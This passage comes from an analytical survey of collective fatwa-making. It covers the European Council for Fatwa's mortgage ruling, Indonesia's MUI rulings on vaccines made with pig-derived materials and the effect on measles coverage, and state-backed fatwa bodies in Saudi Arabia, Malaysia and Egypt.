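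The dissenters also feared that Muslims would stretch the permission to other purchases. The Council itself seems not to have done so. A resolution from a Paris session in 2008, which appears to be the Council's, allows Muslim students to use state loans only if the loans carry no usurious increase. The jurists did not argue that education, like housing, was a need that justified paying interest.

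### Critics in America and the Muslim world

Three weeks after the Dublin session, the League of Sharia Scholars of North America held a conference in Detroit and reached the same conclusion, though its final text based the ruling only on need. Critics treated the two rulings as one, but most of their complaints about procedure concern the Detroit conference.

Mahmud al-Tahhan, a hadith lecturer from Kuwait who attended, wrote that speakers had three minutes each, that nobody produced statistics showing a need for mortgages, and that the organisers had invited economists and educators as well as jurists. The opponents included Wahbah al-Zuhayli of Damascus and two members of the Azhar Academy, Rafat Uthman and Abdullah al-Najjar. They asked the organisers to list their names, and al-Tahhan says the organisers promised to do so but did not. The final text described the minority's view. Al-Sawi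 mentions a press report that the majority was only three votes, but does not vouch for it. The report is hard to reconcile with al-Tahhan's complaint that participants did not vote at the end of each discussion.

In the foreword to al-Sawi's book, Ali al-Salus, an adviser to the Jeddah Academy, used al-Qaradawi's own argument against him. When Tantawi approved bank interest in 1989, al-Qaradawi had replied that only an equal or greater collective ijtihad could revoke the Azhar congress's 1965 ruling. By that standard, thirty scholars in Dublin could not revoke it either. The Council could answer that it had not revoked the ruling, since the congress accepted that necessity may lift a borrower's sin, but the congress had not said the same of need.

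Ujayl al-Nashami, dean of the sharia faculty in Kuwait, argued that jurists who let need override a prohibition were thinking of contracts with some uncertainty in them, such as leases, or of a man who looks at a woman he hopes to marry. They did not extend the principle to riba. He recalled a case from Bukhara, where many people were in debt and Hanafi jurists allowed owners to sell goods with a right to buy them back at the same price. Most other jurists rejected this because the buyer was in effect lending money, with the use of the goods as his return. The case also supports the other side, since it shows that some respected jurists did make concessions to a whole town in debt. Against the argument that paying interest is a lesser matter than taking it, al-Nashami cited a hadith in which the Prophet curses both parties and calls them equal.

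Al-Sawi's best argument is that the Council's two grounds do not fit together. If the Hanafi opinion is right, a Muslim in Europe may deal in riba freely, even if he already owns a house, and may also sell wine and pork there. If need is the reason, the loan remains forbidden in principle, but a poor family in Cairo may have a stronger claim to one than a family in Dublin. The Council took its geographic limit from the first ground and its requirement of need from the second. This is not a contradiction, because two independent arguments can support the same narrow permission, but the Council gave no reason for setting exactly these limits.

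Al-Sawi insisted that the Council's members were sincere and would earn the reward of a jurist who tries and errs. Other critics were harsher. In the early 2000s Salafis, who want to follow the earliest Muslims closely and often look to Saudi scholars, handed out leaflets outside the Dublin centre during sessions. The leaflets called the Council's fatwas "misguided" and the institution "political", and included contrary opinions by the Saudi scholars Ibn Baz and Ibn Uthaymin. Sa'id Ramadan al-Buti, a leading jurist in Damascus who was hostile to minority jurisprudence, wrote that most members had "no relation to fiqh". The Council denied this in its journal.

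### How European Muslims received the ruling

Caeiro's study of the mortgage ruling, *The social construction of Sharīʿa* (2004), treats home loans as a question of Muslim identity as well as of law. It cites Rashid Rida's remark that riba is to jurists what predestination is to theologians, a subject of endless dispute. The ruling did not end the dispute among ordinary Muslims.

Stockholm is a good place to study responses to the council's mortgage ruling because attempts to start Islamic home finance in Scandinavia have failed. *A fatwa and its dialectics* reports on fieldwork in three Islamic centres there, where imams and worshippers disagreed about the ruling. Its strongest supporters and harshest critics had both worked out their own ways of applying or rejecting it.

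Most Norwegians and Danes own their homes, and there is little to rent, which supports the Council's view of renting. In focus groups that Kaja Borchgrevink and Marta Bivand Erdal held in both countries, Muslims weighed the need for a loan against the ban on interest, according to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. PRIO's *Faith, Hope and a Home of One's Own* found that almost all participants thought the ban important but came to different decisions. Only two in ten immigrants from Somalia owned their homes in Norway, though income, work and length of stay also affect that figure. In interviews summarised by PRIO, professional women of Somali and Pakistani origin described two competing norms in their communities, one for taking a mortgage and one against. Such studies show how people reason but do not measure how many buyers relied on the Council.

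Some Muslims ask another authority to interpret the Council's ruling. In *Mortgage under European council fatwa*, a family in Norway with three children and a 76-square-metre flat asks a Hanafi fatwa service whether the ruling lets them sell the flat and borrow again for a bigger home. The answer may depend on which translation they read. In al-Sawi's version, the buyer must have no other house "which suffices him", while the English version on IslamOnline says only that he must not have another house.

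In a 2023 broadcast, a questioner from Norway told al-Sawi that some preachers credited the permission to the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America, and al-Sawi referred him to his book against the permission. The European ruling is also used in Canada, where the Muslim Association of Canada reprints it to answer a Canadian who wants a mortgage. The association doesn't discuss whether Islamic home finance is available to him, although the permission depends on that.

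### The wife who converts

The Council later failed to produce a majority text on whether a woman who converts to Islam may stay married to a husband who does not. Most jurists hold that a Muslim woman may not be married to a non-Muslim man, so her conversion may end the marriage. Members postponed the matter and finally issued a text that lists several positions without choosing one. Caeiro found that both supporters and opponents of the woman's right to stay married read it as permission. Faysal Mawlawi, the vice-chairman, told a questioner online that the Council had issued no fatwa on the subject. Listing the positions avoided the kind of split that the mortgage ruling had caused, but a woman who wrote to the Council for an answer had to choose for herself.

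### Leadership and standing

Al-Qaradawi, who was based in the Gulf, still chaired the Council when it met in Istanbul in October 2016. A deputy prime minister of Turkey and the head of its religious affairs directorate attended the opening, according to the Islamic Cultural Centre of Ireland's *The European Council for Fatwa and Research* (2016). Al-Qaradawi stepped down in 2018. Members elected Abdullah al-Judai, an Iraqi hadith specialist in Leeds, as president and kept Halawa as secretary-general. They chose Suhaib Hasan, who had signed the dissent on mortgages, as deputy president. Global MB Watch, a site critical of the Muslim Brotherhood, took these names from the Council's website for *Leadership Changes at the ECFR* (2018). This appears to be the latest reported change in the Council's leadership.

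The Council held its 35th session in Konya, Turkey, in November 2024. The scholar Ali al-Qaradaghi told members that Muslim minorities faced existential threats (International Union of Muslim Scholars, *Al-Qaradaghi at the 35th Session of the European Council for Fatwa*). The Council has a British branch, the Fatwa Committee UK, and London's Islamic Sharia Council says it works closely with the European Council.

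The Council's origins have become a political liability. On 8 October 2026 the European Parliament voted by 381 to 167, with 15 abstentions, for measures against Islamist infiltration, aimed mainly at the Muslim Brotherhood, as HuffPost Greece reported. A month later a group of civil society organisations objected in a letter to the Parliament's president, which OMCT published as *Serious concerns over European Parliament debate and resolution on Islamist entryism* (2026). Caeiro had noted years earlier that the Federation spread its main institutions across several European countries, perhaps so that no one government could close them all.

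## Indonesia's ulama councils and vaccines made with pork-derived materials

In Indonesia, three national organisations of Muslim scholars (*ulama*) practise collective ijtihad: the Indonesian Ulama Council (Majelis Ulama Indonesia, MUI), Nahdlatul Ulama (NU) and Muhammadiyah. In August 2018, three weeks into a measles-rubella vaccination campaign, MUI ruled that the vaccine was forbidden because its maker used materials from pigs, but that Muslims could use it for the time being out of necessity. Five weeks later, the campaign had reached fewer than a third of the children in Aceh, Riau and West Sumatra.

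### Three bodies

Muhammadiyah, founded in 1912, and NU, founded in 1926, are mass movements with their own schools and millions of followers. MUI, founded in 1975 with encouragement from President Suharto's government, draws scholars from both. In 2018 its general chairman, Ma'ruf Amin, came from NU and its secretary-general, Anwar Abbas, from Muhammadiyah.

Hosen's *Revelation in a Modern Nation State* (2003) notes that Indonesian scholars can issue fatwas without government or court approval. The religious courts handle only family matters, inheritance, gifts and endowments, leaving all other questions to fatwas. The three bodies often disagree on the same issue, according to *Competing Models of Fatwa Authority* (2025).

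Muhammadiyah's fatwas come from its Tarjih council, a body of experts set up in 1927. *Tarjih* means choosing the stronger of two conflicting pieces of evidence. The council met 23 times between 1927 and 1998. Muhammadiyah does not recognise an individual member's opinion as its own. Its members go directly to the Qur'an and the Sunna and accept the schools' opinions only where those sources support them. They reject taqlid and expect a lay follower to understand the basis of a ruling before accepting it.

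The medieval theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) required a mujtahid to know the roughly five hundred legal verses of the Qur'an, the hadith literature, the points already settled by consensus, Arabic, and the rules for deriving law from texts. Muhammadiyah has an unusual reason for deciding in groups. It holds that its scholars can meet these conditions jointly, and so perform ijtihad, even if none of them meets all the conditions alone. But someone still has to weigh a point of grammar against the reliability of a hadith, and a member who knows only one of the two must take the other on trust.

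Hosen finds Muhammadiyah's method unclear. The organization issued fatwas from 1929 but did not explain how it reached them until 1989, in what he calls technical guidance for members. It takes principles from different schools without saying why it prefers one to another. In a ruling on life insurance, it used three methods at once, and the result was ambiguous.

NU's deliberation sessions (*bahtsul masail*) bring together scholars largely from its Islamic boarding schools. The scholars first look for an answer in the recognised books of the schools of law. If they find none, they compare the new case with one that the books decide. They reason afresh, using the methods of earlier jurists, only after trying both. Muhammadiyah regards those books as products of medieval societies and holds that they cannot settle modern questions by themselves.

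MUI's Fatwa Commission hears specialists and then decides in a plenary session. Provinces have their own MUI councils, and *The Implementation of Ijtihād Jamā'iy in MUI's Fatwa Commission* (Bahrudin, Suryanto and Aslam, 2020) examines how the Lampung council practices collective ijtihad.

### A late request

Indonesia has vaccinated children against measles since 1982, and its state manufacturer, Bio Farma, used to make the vaccine. In 2017 the government switched to a combined measles-rubella vaccine from the Serum Institute of India. Rubella is mild in children but can kill or disable a child in the womb. The first phase of the campaign covered the six provinces of Java, where the Indonesian Ministry of Health (2017) counted 35,141,969 vaccinated children, 100 percent of its target. The second phase began on 1 August 2018 in the other 28 provinces and aimed to vaccinate 95 percent of their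 31.9 million children aged nine months to under fifteen years.

MUI had not ruled on the Indian vaccine before the Java phase. Its Fatwa 4 of 2016 approved immunisation in general and asked for halal (lawful) vaccines. The ministry welcomed the fatwa in *Dukung Pekan Imunisasi Nasional (PIN), MUI Terbitkan Fatwa tentang Imunisasi* (2016) because many parents were unsure whether vaccines were lawful. According to Bio Farma's *Ma'ruf Amin*, the MUI chairman complained that the ministry did not ask about the vaccine itself until 2018. The second phase was already under way when the two sides met on 3 August. The minister sent a written request on 6 August. Four days later the Indonesian Ministry of Health (2018) said that the campaign would continue while it helped to speed up halal certification.

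### Fatwa 33 of 2018

MUI's halal auditors reported on 15 August, based on documents from the Serum Institute, that the maker used gelatin from pig skin, the enzyme trypsin from pig pancreas, and human cells. Another ingredient had probably come into contact with pig material.

On 17 August the Fatwa Commission heard health officials, paediatricians, the government's immunisation advisers and the director of Bio Farma. They reported 57,056 suspected cases of measles and rubella since 2014, with 22 deaths by the end of 2017. They also explained that Japan made a similar vaccine only for its own use and that the World Health Organization had not yet recommended a Chinese one. The plenary session adopted its ruling three days later. In Fatwa 33, MUI (2018) stated the law in four clauses:

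1. Using a vaccine that contains or exploits pig material is forbidden.
2. The Serum Institute's vaccine is forbidden, because its maker uses material from pigs.
3. Muslims may use it "at present", because there is a necessity, because no halal and pure alternative has been found, and because trusted experts have explained the danger of not immunising.
4. The permission lapses if a halal and pure vaccine appears.

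The Qur'an forbids pork but excuses anyone forced by circumstances to eat it. The commission also relied on the Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi (d. 1277), who allowed a man to wear pigskin if he had nothing else to protect him from deadly cold. A hadith forbids treating illness with forbidden things, but al-Nawawi applied similar texts only where a lawful medicine is available.

A healthy child is not in danger of dying when vaccinated, so vaccination is harder to justify than wearing pigskin in the cold. The commission answered by citing the definition of necessity given by Wahbah al-Zuhayli, the Damascus jurist who had opposed the Detroit mortgage ruling. He held that a probable fear of death is enough and that nobody has to wait until death is near.

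### One ruling, two headlines

The ruling called the vaccine forbidden but permitted its use, and newspapers could accurately report either part. The New Daily's *Indonesia's top Islamic body issues fatwa against measles vaccine* (2018) called the vaccine "religiously forbidden" in its headline and mentioned the permission further down. Kompas' *MUI Don't Hesitate to Receive MR Vaccination* (2018) told Indonesians that they should no longer hesitate to get vaccinated. In September, Ma'ruf Amin went further and called the vaccine allowed and even obligatory, though the fatwa's four clauses do not use the word "obligatory".

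Officials were as divided as the newspapers. Fadli and Harahap (2018) reported in *MUI edict hinders MR immunization drive in Pekanbaru, Riau Islands* that a local health agency had halted vaccination because of the fatwa. In Aceh, the only province whose formal legal system is Islamic law, the government suspended vaccination the day MUI ruled. Doctors and midwives there argued without success that the fatwa allowed the campaign to continue.

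*It was tidak cocok (incompatible)* (2025), an ethnography of vaccine refusal in Aceh's capital, describes the meeting that followed about a month later. Supporters of vaccination showed that Aceh had more measles deaths per head in 2017 than the country as a whole. A senior official replied that measles was no emergency, because road accidents had killed more than eight hundred people in the province that year, more than measles had killed in five years. Another suggested that the emergency principle might not apply in the same way to the Acehnese, because they were very sensitive about forbidden things. He wanted a fatwa from the province's own ulama council, the MPU, which was founded in 1966, before MUI.

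The MPU's chairman then told the meeting that people should use the vaccine if the medical experts were right about the emergency, but could not use it if the emergency ended. This was almost exactly MUI's position, but it persuaded the Aceh government, which let vaccination resume as long as parents could refuse. Nobody in the ethnographer's account pointed out a weakness in the road-accident argument. In MUI's reasoning, necessity depends on whether a danger is serious and has no lawful remedy, not on how it ranks among causes of death.

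### Coverage

The table compares the campaign with a 2017 national survey, a year before the fatwa. *Religion and Measles Vaccination in Indonesia, 1991-2017* (Harapan, Shields and colleagues, 2021) reports the survey figures, which are the share of one-year-olds vaccinated against measles. The September counts cover children up to fifteen and come from The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi campaigns for MR vaccine amid low coverage* (2018) and the Indonesian Ministry of Health (2018).

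| | Measles vaccination, 2017 survey | Campaign, 16 September 2018 | Campaign, 24 September 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh | 54% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Riau | 55% | 22.5% | 26.7% |
| West Sumatra | – | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Bali | – | – | 87.5% |
| West Papua | – | – | 91.8% |
| All provinces covered | 79% | 47.4% | 51.1% |

The campaign counts are rough. Aceh's running total fell between the two dates, which cannot happen if both figures are correct. In North Sumatra, the paper and digital reports for 15 September differed by five percentage points.

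In late September, The Jakarta Post's *Aceh MUI fully supports MR immunization* (2018) reported that the provincial ulama council backed the campaign, when Aceh had vaccinated 76,461 of 1.5 million children. The government extended the campaign, and coverage across the 28 provinces eventually reached 73 percent. Aceh finished at 7.6 percent and its capital at 5 percent, so the MPU chairman's support brought in few more children.

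### How much of the shortfall was due to the fatwa

In the *Science* news report *Indonesian fatwa causes immunization rates to drop*, Rochmyaningsih (2018) blamed the drop on the ruling and on confusion among parents and local clerics. The best data are in *Factors affecting vaccination demand in Indonesia*, by Jusril, Rachmi and colleagues, which covers 395 districts. In 62 of them, officials paused the campaign because of resistance to the vaccine. Average coverage was 42 percent in those districts and 81 percent in the rest. Districts whose immunisation programmes were weak before the campaign did not do significantly worse than those with strong programmes, so poor services do not seem to explain the gap.

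This shows that pauses were associated with low coverage, but it does not isolate the fatwa's effect. Jusril and colleagues recorded pauses due to hesitancy of any kind, and write that major religious groups withdrew their support soon after the campaign began. A pause also lowers coverage directly, because clinics stop vaccinating even the children of willing parents. The researchers had daily figures from 6,462 health facilities but analysed coverage at the end of the campaign. Comparing the daily figures before and after 20 August would be a better test of the fatwa's effect.

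Some of the resistance began before the ruling. A year earlier, The Jakarta Post's *Puritanism imperils vaccination program* (2017) described parents who refused vaccines because they believed the vaccines contained a pork enzyme. Aceh and Riau had the lowest measles coverage in the 2017 survey, but their rates were more than 50 percent, far above what the campaign achieved.

Other explanations also account for only part of the drop. *Indonesia's ambitious plans to tackle measles-rubella*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, had warned that the islands beyond Java would be much harder to reach. Yet West Papua, one of the most remote provinces, had the highest coverage in September. In Aceh, a seven-year-old boy became paralysed after he was vaccinated on the fifth day of the campaign, which caused public anger, though investigators found no link to the vaccine. Java had similar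 cases in 2017 and still met its target.

Distrust of the government is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Aceh fought a long separatist war against Jakarta that ended only in 2005. Most parents there also refused a diphtheria vaccine a year after the measles-rubella campaign, although there were no rumours about pork in it. The measles-rubella campaign took place before a presidential election, when Ma'ruf Amin had just become President Joko Widodo's running mate, so people who disliked the president had a reason to discount MUI's permission. *Covid-19 vaccine hesitancy in Indonesia* (Higashikata, 2023) examines whether trust in the government, including the 2019 vote, explains vaccination rates.

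The dispute over pork probably explains much of the difference between the two phases. Officials used the same vaccine in Java in 2017 and reached their target, although MUI's fatwa secretary counted West Java, East Java and Banten among the provinces where religious objections were common. National measles coverage in 2017 was also the same among Muslim and non-Muslim children, at 79 percent, but Harapan and colleagues had to estimate religion for that year from each province's population. In 2018 West Papua and Bali, where Muslims are a minority, were ahead of all the other provinces.

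How much the fatwa itself contributed is less certain, because the rumour came first and would have continued without it. MUI confirmed the rumour and gave officials in Aceh a reason to stop vaccinating. People who were already reluctant acted on the word "forbidden", and the permission did little to change their minds. Saudi banks and surgeons likewise followed the academies' rulings when the rulings suited them. The national effect does not seem to have lasted. The US Centers for Disease Control, in *Progress Toward Measles and Rubella Elimination*, puts first-dose coverage at 88 percent in 2019, before the pandemic reduced it.

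### The AstraZeneca ruling

MUI faced the same question in March 2021, but this time a halal alternative existed. In January its Fatwa Commission had declared the Chinese Sinovac vaccine against COVID-19 halal. MUI's auditors then found that AstraZeneca's suppliers used pig trypsin to prepare the vaccine's seed stock and to detach the cells in which the virus grows from the tiny carriers that hold them. The auditors listed no pig material among the ingredients added to the finished vaccine.

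In Fatwa 14, MUI (2021) again ruled that the vaccine was forbidden but could be used for the time being. A halal vaccine now existed, so the commission argued that there was too little of it. Indonesia needed about 427 million doses, and Sinovac could supply only 122.5 million that year. The commission described the situation as a need that ranks as a necessity, applying the maxim that the European Council had used for mortgages. In 2018 it had cited a stricter rule, under which need can lift a ban imposed for an outside reason, but only necessity can lift a ban on something forbidden in itself. Some Indonesians rejected the 2021 permission, arguing that a person who can get a halal vaccine is under no necessity.

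This ruling was also clearer to the public because the commission added a clause obliging Muslims to take part in the vaccination programme, and the Indonesian Ministry of Health (2021) presented the fatwa as a permission that should end all doubt. Even so, MUI's provincial council in East Java declared the same vaccine lawful outright.

Rosa (2023), in *Hukum Penggunaan Vaksin Astrazeneca*, defends the East Java view with the doctrine of transformation (*istihalah*), under which an impure thing becomes pure when it turns into something else, as when wine becomes vinegar. Rosa argues that the long production process changes the substance and form of the pig material. The Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences had accepted the same argument for gelatin from pigs. At a 2011 workshop in Indonesia, members of MUI, NU and Muhammadiyah agreed that a rotavirus vaccine made with pig products should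 count as halal, according to *Knowledge and attitudes towards rotavirus diarrhea and the vaccine amongst healthcare providers*.

The doctrine applies more clearly to gelatin than to trypsin. Collagen from pig skin becomes a different substance when it is made into gelatin, but manufacturers use trypsin during production and then remove it. The dispute over AstraZeneca's vaccine is therefore mainly about whether using pig material during manufacture makes the product forbidden. MUI holds that it does. Most of the older jurists it quoted in 2018 belonged to the Shafi'i school, which places pigs in the most severe class of impurity.

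The disagreement between MUI and its own branch also suggests that conflicting answers do not come mainly from having several national bodies. *Kontroversi Fatwa Astrazeneca*, a study of the dispute, treats it as a contest within MUI. Having several councils can help a questioner who wants a second opinion, and in Aceh a local council persuaded officials whom Jakarta could not. But a vaccine protects a community only if most parents accept it, and officials who wanted to refuse could choose the council they preferred.

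### Certifier and mufti

MUI's auditors examine food, medicines and cosmetics for halal certification, and its Fatwa Commission decides whether a product qualifies. The first two clauses of the 2018 fatwa dealt with how the vaccine was made, which is what matters for certification. The third clause told parents that their children were allowed to have it. The order of the clauses made no legal difference, but it may be one reason so many people heard only that the vaccine was forbidden.

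MUI's double role as fatwa council and halal certifier has advantages. Its auditors could establish what the Serum Institute used, while most fatwa councils would have had to rely on the government or the company. MUI also used the fatwa to tell the government to guarantee halal vaccines and manufacturers to have their products certified, which put pressure on producers but also meant more work for MUI as certifier. There is no sign that this interest shaped the ruling, and its Shafi'i sources are enough to explain it. Still, if the commission accepted transformation for vaccines, companies that use pig gelatin in sweets or capsules could ask it to accept transformation for their products too.

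A vaccine that is forbidden but conditionally permitted also cannot carry the halal symbol. Health workers in Yogyakarta told researchers studying the rotavirus vaccine that parents did not need a long explanation and were content to see the symbol on the vial.

Measles returned to East Java in 2025, infecting more than 2,000 children in eight months and killing 17 people, 16 of whom had not been immunised (Tarigan, *After 17 die in measles outbreak, Indonesia launches vaccination campaign*). *Halal concerns drive vaccine hesitancy as Indonesia fights measles outbreak* (Associated Press, 2025) quotes a plea for the government to find a halal vaccine. Finding one would end MUI's permission. In May 2026, AFP's *Vitamins over vaccines misinformation entrenched amid Indonesia measles surge* described the 2018 fatwa simply as a ruling that vaccines made with pork-derived materials were permissible.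 It also quotes Yusran, a businessman in Makassar who had vaccinated none of his five children because he feared that the ingredients were not halal.

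## Fatwa councils with the force of law: Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Egypt

MUI had no power to make anyone follow its fatwa permitting the measles-rubella vaccine, so Indonesian officials who disliked it could wait for another council's opinion. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Egypt, by contrast, use state power to back the opinions of official scholars. A 2010 Saudi royal order allows only scholars approved by the king to issue public fatwas. A Malaysian state can make a fatwa binding on its Muslim residents by publishing it in the official gazette. In Egypt, people who issue fatwas without authorisation have risked prison since 2025.

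### Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars

King Faisal established Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars and its Permanent Committee for Scholarly Research and Ifta (fatwa-giving) by royal decree on 29 August 1971. (Egypt has a separate Council of Senior Scholars at Al-Azhar.) The Saudi Council advises the king on religious matters. The Committee, made up of Council members, prepares research papers for the Council and answers questions from the public on belief, worship and social life. Muslims in many countries write to it, and its collected fatwas fill 32 volumes. The Committee's members have included Bakr Abu Zayd, who argued against brain death while he was president of the Jeddah Academy, and Abdullah al-Mani', who defended the banks' tawarruq before the Makkah Council.

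The king appoints every member of the Council. In February 2009 King Abdullah enlarged it to 21 members and for the first time admitted scholars from all four Sunni schools, not only the Hanbali. Christopher Boucek writes in *Saudi Fatwa Restrictions and the State-Clerical Relationship* (Carnegie Endowment, 2010) that the government rarely consults religious scholars while making a decision and usually asks for their approval after acting. The caliphs Abu Bakr and Umar, whom advocates of collective ijtihad cite as models, consulted before deciding. Council members who disagree with the government usually keep silent. Not long before Boucek wrote, the government dismissed a member who had publicly criticised its policy, which had never happened before.

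According to the BESA Center's *The Struggle Over Religious Edicts in Saudi Arabia* (2010), the royal family has no popular mandate and depends on the scholars for legitimacy, so it has to control them to ensure that they keep providing it.

In August 2010 King Abdullah ordered the Grand Mufti to limit fatwas to members of the Council and to advise him which of them were fit to give them. Al Arabiya's *Saudi king limits clerics allowed to issue fatwas* (2010) reports that the king would also consider scholars from the Permanent Committee. The stated reason, according to The National, was that unofficial fatwas were causing disputes among Muslims. The king exempted individual questions about worship, dealings and personal matters, as long as the answer stayed between the scholar and the questioner. A kidney patient could still ask a scholar she trusted whether to accept her brother's organ,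 but the scholar could not publish his answer on a website.

Similar rules had existed since at least 2005, but officials had seldom enforced them. This time the Council set up a committee with offices around the kingdom to supervise fatwas. The Ministry of Islamic Affairs told preachers to explain the order in their Friday sermons. The telecommunications regulator warned websites that broke the ban and blocked three of them in early September. Salman al-Awda, a well-known preacher, closed the fatwa section of his own site before the regulator could.

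The king publicly reprimanded the conservative scholar Yousef al-Ahmed for objecting to women working as supermarket cashiers. But al-bab's *Battle of the fatwas* (2010) points out that the ban also affected scholars more liberal than the official line. Abdul Muhsin al-Obaikan, an adviser to the royal court who had recently called for a minimum marriage age for girls, lost his radio programme because he did not belong to the Council. The Saudi political writer Khalid al-Dakhil expected the order to help the king push through reforms, according to Stabroek News' *Saudi fatwa ruling seeks to contain the clergy* (2010).

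The order did not remove the most extreme opinions. Abd al-Rahman al-Barrak, a senior scholar with no official post, had written in February 2010 that people who support free mixing of the sexes should be executed unless they recant. He continued to issue fatwas, and Boucek thought him too prominent and independent for the state to punish. Saleh al-Luhaydan, who headed the Council's new supervisory committee, had issued a fatwa in 2008 that seemed to permit the execution of television station owners who broadcast immoral material.

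### How a Malaysian fatwa becomes law

Malaysia's constitution leaves Islamic matters to the states, which may legislate on Islamic law for "persons professing the religion of Islam". Each state has its own fatwa committee. The rules in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, are in an enactment of 2003, which the judges quote in the Federal Court of Malaysia's *SIS Forum (M) & Anor v Jawatankuasa Fatwa Negeri Selangor & Ors* (2025). A fatwa there goes through five steps:

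1. The sultan orders the committee to prepare a fatwa, the committee decides to do so itself, or somebody asks for one in a letter to the mufti. The question must be unsettled or controversial.
2. The mufti may order research and a working paper.
3. The mufti calls a meeting, at which the committee discusses the proposed fatwa.
4. The committee's text goes to the state's Islamic Religious Council, which may recommend it to the sultan.
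5. If the sultan assents, the religious council has the text printed in the state gazette.

Under the enactment, a statement by the committee becomes a fatwa only when it appears in the gazette. It then binds every Muslim in Selangor "as a dictate of his religion", except where Islamic law permits a different personal observance, and every court in the state must recognise it. Anyone who disobeys it commits an offence. A gazetted fatwa therefore does not fit al-Khurashi's classical definition of a fatwa as a non-binding statement. Fatwas by Malaysia's National Fatwa Committee have no legal force in a state until that state gazettes them.

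None of the five steps requires the committee to hear the people whom the fatwa concerns.

### The Sisters in Islam case

Sisters in Islam, which works through the non-profit company SIS Forum (Malaysia), campaigns for Muslim women's rights and against religious laws and policies that it considers discriminatory. In July 2014 the Selangor committee, on the sultan's instructions, adopted a fatwa that declared SIS Forum deviant for its liberalism and religious pluralism, without defining either term. According to Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, the committee neither informed nor consulted Sisters in Islam beforehand.

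The company and its co-founder Zainah Anwar asked the High Court to quash the fatwa. Malaysia has both civil and syariah courts. The syariah courts apply Islamic law to Muslims on certain matters, and since 1988 the constitution has barred civil courts from hearing anything within the syariah courts' jurisdiction. Parliament added this bar because civil judges had sometimes overruled religious ones. In 1971, for example, the High Court changed a custody arrangement that a Muslim judge had made for a divorced couple.

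The High Court dismissed the case on 27 August 2019, holding that only a syariah court could hear it, as The Star (2019) reported. It also found that the fatwa could apply to the company because the people who ran it were Muslims. G25, a group of prominent Malays, said the judgment implied that fatwa committees had wide arbitrary powers (The Star's *G25* (2019)). The High Court had relied partly on a Selangor provision that let syariah courts review religious authorities' decisions. The Federal Court struck down that provision in a separate challenge by the company, *SIS Forum (Malaysia) v. Kerajaan Negeri Selangor* (2022).

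The fatwa itself stood for another three years. In March 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld it by two votes to one, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Malaysian Court of Appeal Upholds Fatwa Declaring A Company 'Deviant'*. The dissenting judge objected that the committee had not heard the organisation or explained its terms. The judge also thought the committee should have referred the matter to the national committee, because the fatwa gave instructions to federal agencies.

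On 19 June 2025 the Federal Court allowed the appeal by three votes to one. The state's religious authorities had argued that a fatwa is only an opinion, which government agencies are free to ignore. This is close to the classical view, but the majority replied that Selangor's own enactment makes a gazetted fatwa binding, and that anyone could ask a syariah court to enforce it. A fatwa with the force of law must stay within the powers that the constitution gives the states, and these do not cover social media or the seizure of publications, which are federal matters.

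The majority also held that a company cannot profess a religion, since it cannot believe, pray, fast or go on pilgrimage. The authorities pointed out that companies pay zakat, the Islamic alms tax, but the judges answered that paying it on behalf of Muslim members does not make a company a believer. They left the question of whether liberalism is contrary to Islam to the committee and the syariah courts.

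| Fatwa of 2014 | After the 2025 judgment |
|---|---|
| SIS Forum, and any individual, organisation or institution that holds to liberalism and religious pluralism, is deviant | Valid for individuals only |
| Publications with such ideas must be banned and may be seized | Void |
| The federal communications commission must block social media sites that contradict Islamic teaching | Void |
| Individuals who hold these views must repent | Valid |

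The dissenting judge, Abu Bakar Jais, thought it wrong that Muslims could escape a fatwa by forming a company, since no company exists without people. The state's religious council made the same complaint. Its chairman feared that groups would spread deviant teachings behind company names, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Sultan of Selangor disappointed, sad with Federal Court's SIS fatwa ruling*. The sultan urged the organisation to stop calling itself Sisters in Islam.

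The majority had largely answered this objection by noting that the word "individual" in the fatwa already covers the Muslims behind the company. The organisation can therefore keep publishing, but any member in Selangor who holds the condemned views is still under a binding order to repent. *Malaysian Federal Court Held that a Fatwa Cannot Declare a Company 'Deviant'* (See, 2025) calls the judgment a landmark because it confirms that civil courts may review how a state makes a fatwa and whether the fatwa is constitutional. But the judges declined to decide whether a committee must hear people before condemning them, or whether a fatwa may restrict freedom of expression.

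Later decisions suggest that the judgment has not made fatwas easy to challenge. In September 2024 the fatwa committee of Perlis, a small northern state, found that the business group GISBH promoted deviant beliefs and exploited its members, including women and children. Free Malaysia Today's *Court rejects GISBH's bid to review Perlis fatwa declaring it deviant* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a High Court judge refused to review the fatwa. He reasoned that the state's ruler had consented to it and that a civil court cannot question the ruler's prerogative to do so. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Federal Court's judgment, since the Sultan of Selangor had to assent to the 2014 fatwa too.

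In September 2026 another High Court refused GISBH and its chief executive permission to challenge a fatwa issued in the state of Kedah (The Star's *Alor Setar High Court dismisses GISBH, CEO's bid to challenge Kedah fatwa* (2026)). The group's appeal over a Selangor fatwa was still pending in late October, according to Astro Awani's *Mahkamah Rayuan benarkan GISB lanjut tempoh fail rekod rayuan* (2026).

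### Egypt's fatwa law of 2025

Al-Azhar and Egypt's Ministry of Religious Endowments, which runs the mosques, spent years competing over who may give fatwas. In 2017 Al-Azhar drew up a list of approved muftis that omitted the minister and Usama al-Azhari, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's adviser on religion. The stated objection to al-Azhari was that his doctorate was in theology instead of law, although the Carnegie Endowment (2017) noted that some people on the list had no doctorate. The ministry put both men on its own list. Al-Azhari had become minister of religious endowments by July 2024.

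Parliament had considered earlier bills. In June 2018 Al-Azhar's Council of Senior Scholars rejected a proposal to let the ministry's fatwa department issue fatwas, because its staff lacked legal training (Al-Monitor, 2018). Another bill failed in 2020 amid similar disputes. During that debate, the grand mufti, Shawki Allam, told members of parliament that Egypt was suffering from "fatwa chaos", according to Ahram Online's *Regulating fatwas*.

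In March 2025 the government introduced a new bill that distinguished public fatwas, on matters that affect society, from private ones, on an individual's own affairs. Al-Azhar objected to the ministry having its own fatwa committees. Ali Gomaa, the former mufti who had defended the 2002 ruling on bank returns, chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the bill. He insisted that parliament was sovereign, and he kept the ministry's role.

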